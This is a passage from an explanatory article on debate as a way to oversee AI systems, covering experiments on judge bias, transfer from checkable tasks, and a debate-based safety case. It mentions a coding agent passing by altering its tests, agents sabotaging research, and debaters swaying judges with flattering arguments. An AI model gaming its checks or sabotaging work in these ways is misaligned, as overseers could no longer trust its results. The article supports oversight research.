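Their other measurements suggest a simpler explanation. The judge tended to favour the same side of a question whoever defended it, picking that side on average in about 85% of the debates on a question and 78% of the consultancies. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own views played a large part, but they didn't measure those views. Language models often share opinions, so a debater defending its own view may also have been defending the judge's.

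A separate test of argument quality gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 rate pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one for the other side. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but they doubt that this explanation, which comes from human psychology, applies to models.

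Persuasiveness and argument quality gave conflicting results, and without an answer key the researchers could not check which was the better guide to the truth.

Some faults were visible even without a known answer. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won far more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. Speaking order shouldn't decide a moral question, so the researchers could tell this was a bias. Having both debaters write at the same time removes that advantage.

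### Carrying results over from checkable tasks

Most of the case for debate depends on transfer, meaning developing a method on questions with known answers and then using it on questions without them. Experimenters could simulate this by tuning every prompt, word limit and judge on mathematics, then running the finished method once on another subject, with the answer key hidden until the end.

The results so far suggest that transfer is uncertain even between subjects with checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate was much better than showing the judge the solution alone in the successful pairings on code and puzzles. In mathematics, only one of three pairings clearly benefited. A sealed test would include only subjects with definite answers, so it would also leave open the harder question of whether debate helps in subjects without them.

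Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that developers will need something like debate anyway. Even coding has qualities that tests can't measure, such as whether a program is easy to maintain. An AI agent's work on a single task can run to millions of tokens, too much for people to read during training. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect current models to judge the next generation's work during training, and they want debate to make those judgments more accurate. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules as needed.

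They are mainly worried about what a model learns from undeserved rewards. A coding agent might find that it can pass its tests by altering them. If training rewards this often enough, the agent may learn more generally that the end justifies the means. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find such flaws unless something counteracts it. Their mathematics experiment suggests that a critic can counteract this for a while.

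They say the most critical open question is whether their results transfer to tasks without checkable answers. In mathematics, a judge can fall back on working out the answer. Without that option, it may be much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. In the mathematics debates, the critic won some of the judge's votes by complaining about a problem's wording, but rarely a majority. This tactic might succeed more often in open-ended research, where ambiguities are much more common.

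The plan to revise the rules also depends on people noticing what is wrong. Kenton and colleagues had accuracy curves to guide them, but on open-ended tasks they would have only transcripts, rewards and perhaps a stronger model's opinion, all of which can look reassuring even when something is wrong.

### The conditions in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company's offline data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

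- Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
- When they play that well, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays that low during use, because training continues.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions serious harm would require. If an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, about one of them will be bad. If sabotaging a research project takes 20 bad actions, that is well below the number needed. But without an answer key, nobody can measure the error rate directly.

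The version UK AISI published online explains how the argument gets around this. It compares debate with an imaginary process, M, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each line of reasoning. M would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows only one line, but skilled debaters should choose it with all the others in mind, much as one game of Go gives evidence about which player is better.

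The developer would then have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true. Mathematical proof could help with the first if the debate rules can handle obfuscated arguments. It can't establish that M's answers are true, because that depends partly on whether human judgments are accurate. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only one part at a time could miss this even in M.

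Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, but they warn that the results may not carry over to other subjects. There, a developer could check whether verdicts look reasonable and whether people show known biases, but unknown biases would remain. It is also unclear how much systematic error there could be before the argument fails. The safety case therefore relies on a theory about how debate finds the truth instead of on known answers, but at least one part of that theory still has to be tested on questions with known answers.

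The two groups differ on which questions debate should cover. Buhl and colleagues leave value judgments out of their safety case and expect people to be less biased about technical research. Kenton and colleagues include difficult value judgments among the tasks where oversight is most needed. Buhl and colleagues also say that current techniques can't support a strong safety argument of this kind, though they hope better ones will.

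### How much imperfect judgment can support

In an online discussion of the safety case, a critic worried that powerful AI would push people into unfamiliar questions where their judgment fails. The critic's main example was philosophy, because people readily accept mistaken philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them.

A defender of debate thought that imperfect theories could still be useful, as Newtonian physics is despite being wrong at very high speeds. The critic objected that nobody can define precisely where such theories hold, and that an AI built on a flawed one could do very badly against an adversary.

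The defender answered that, even before anyone discovered relativity, people could know the range of speeds at which they had tested Newton's theory. Similarly, a debate might show that a question falls outside the range where the available theory is known to work, and end without an answer. People would then be unable to use some of the knowledge in their AI systems, but the defender thought there was a chance that they could manage without it.

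Another participant distinguished questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from those that have no true answer and call for moral deliberation. On this view, debate needs to handle only the first kind, so failing to settle ethical questions would not count against it.

Irving, who led the 2018 proposal, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in a 90-minute public debate in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that current human institutions, or anything close to them, probably cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving strongly disagreed.

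Irving is now chief scientist at Resolution, a new research organisation. Resolution starts from the view that experiments on today's models can only approach superhuman AI from below, so it plans to supplement them with small experiments and mathematical models that reproduce problems expected above human level. These might show, for example, that one family of training methods overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't, before anyone has a superhuman model to test.
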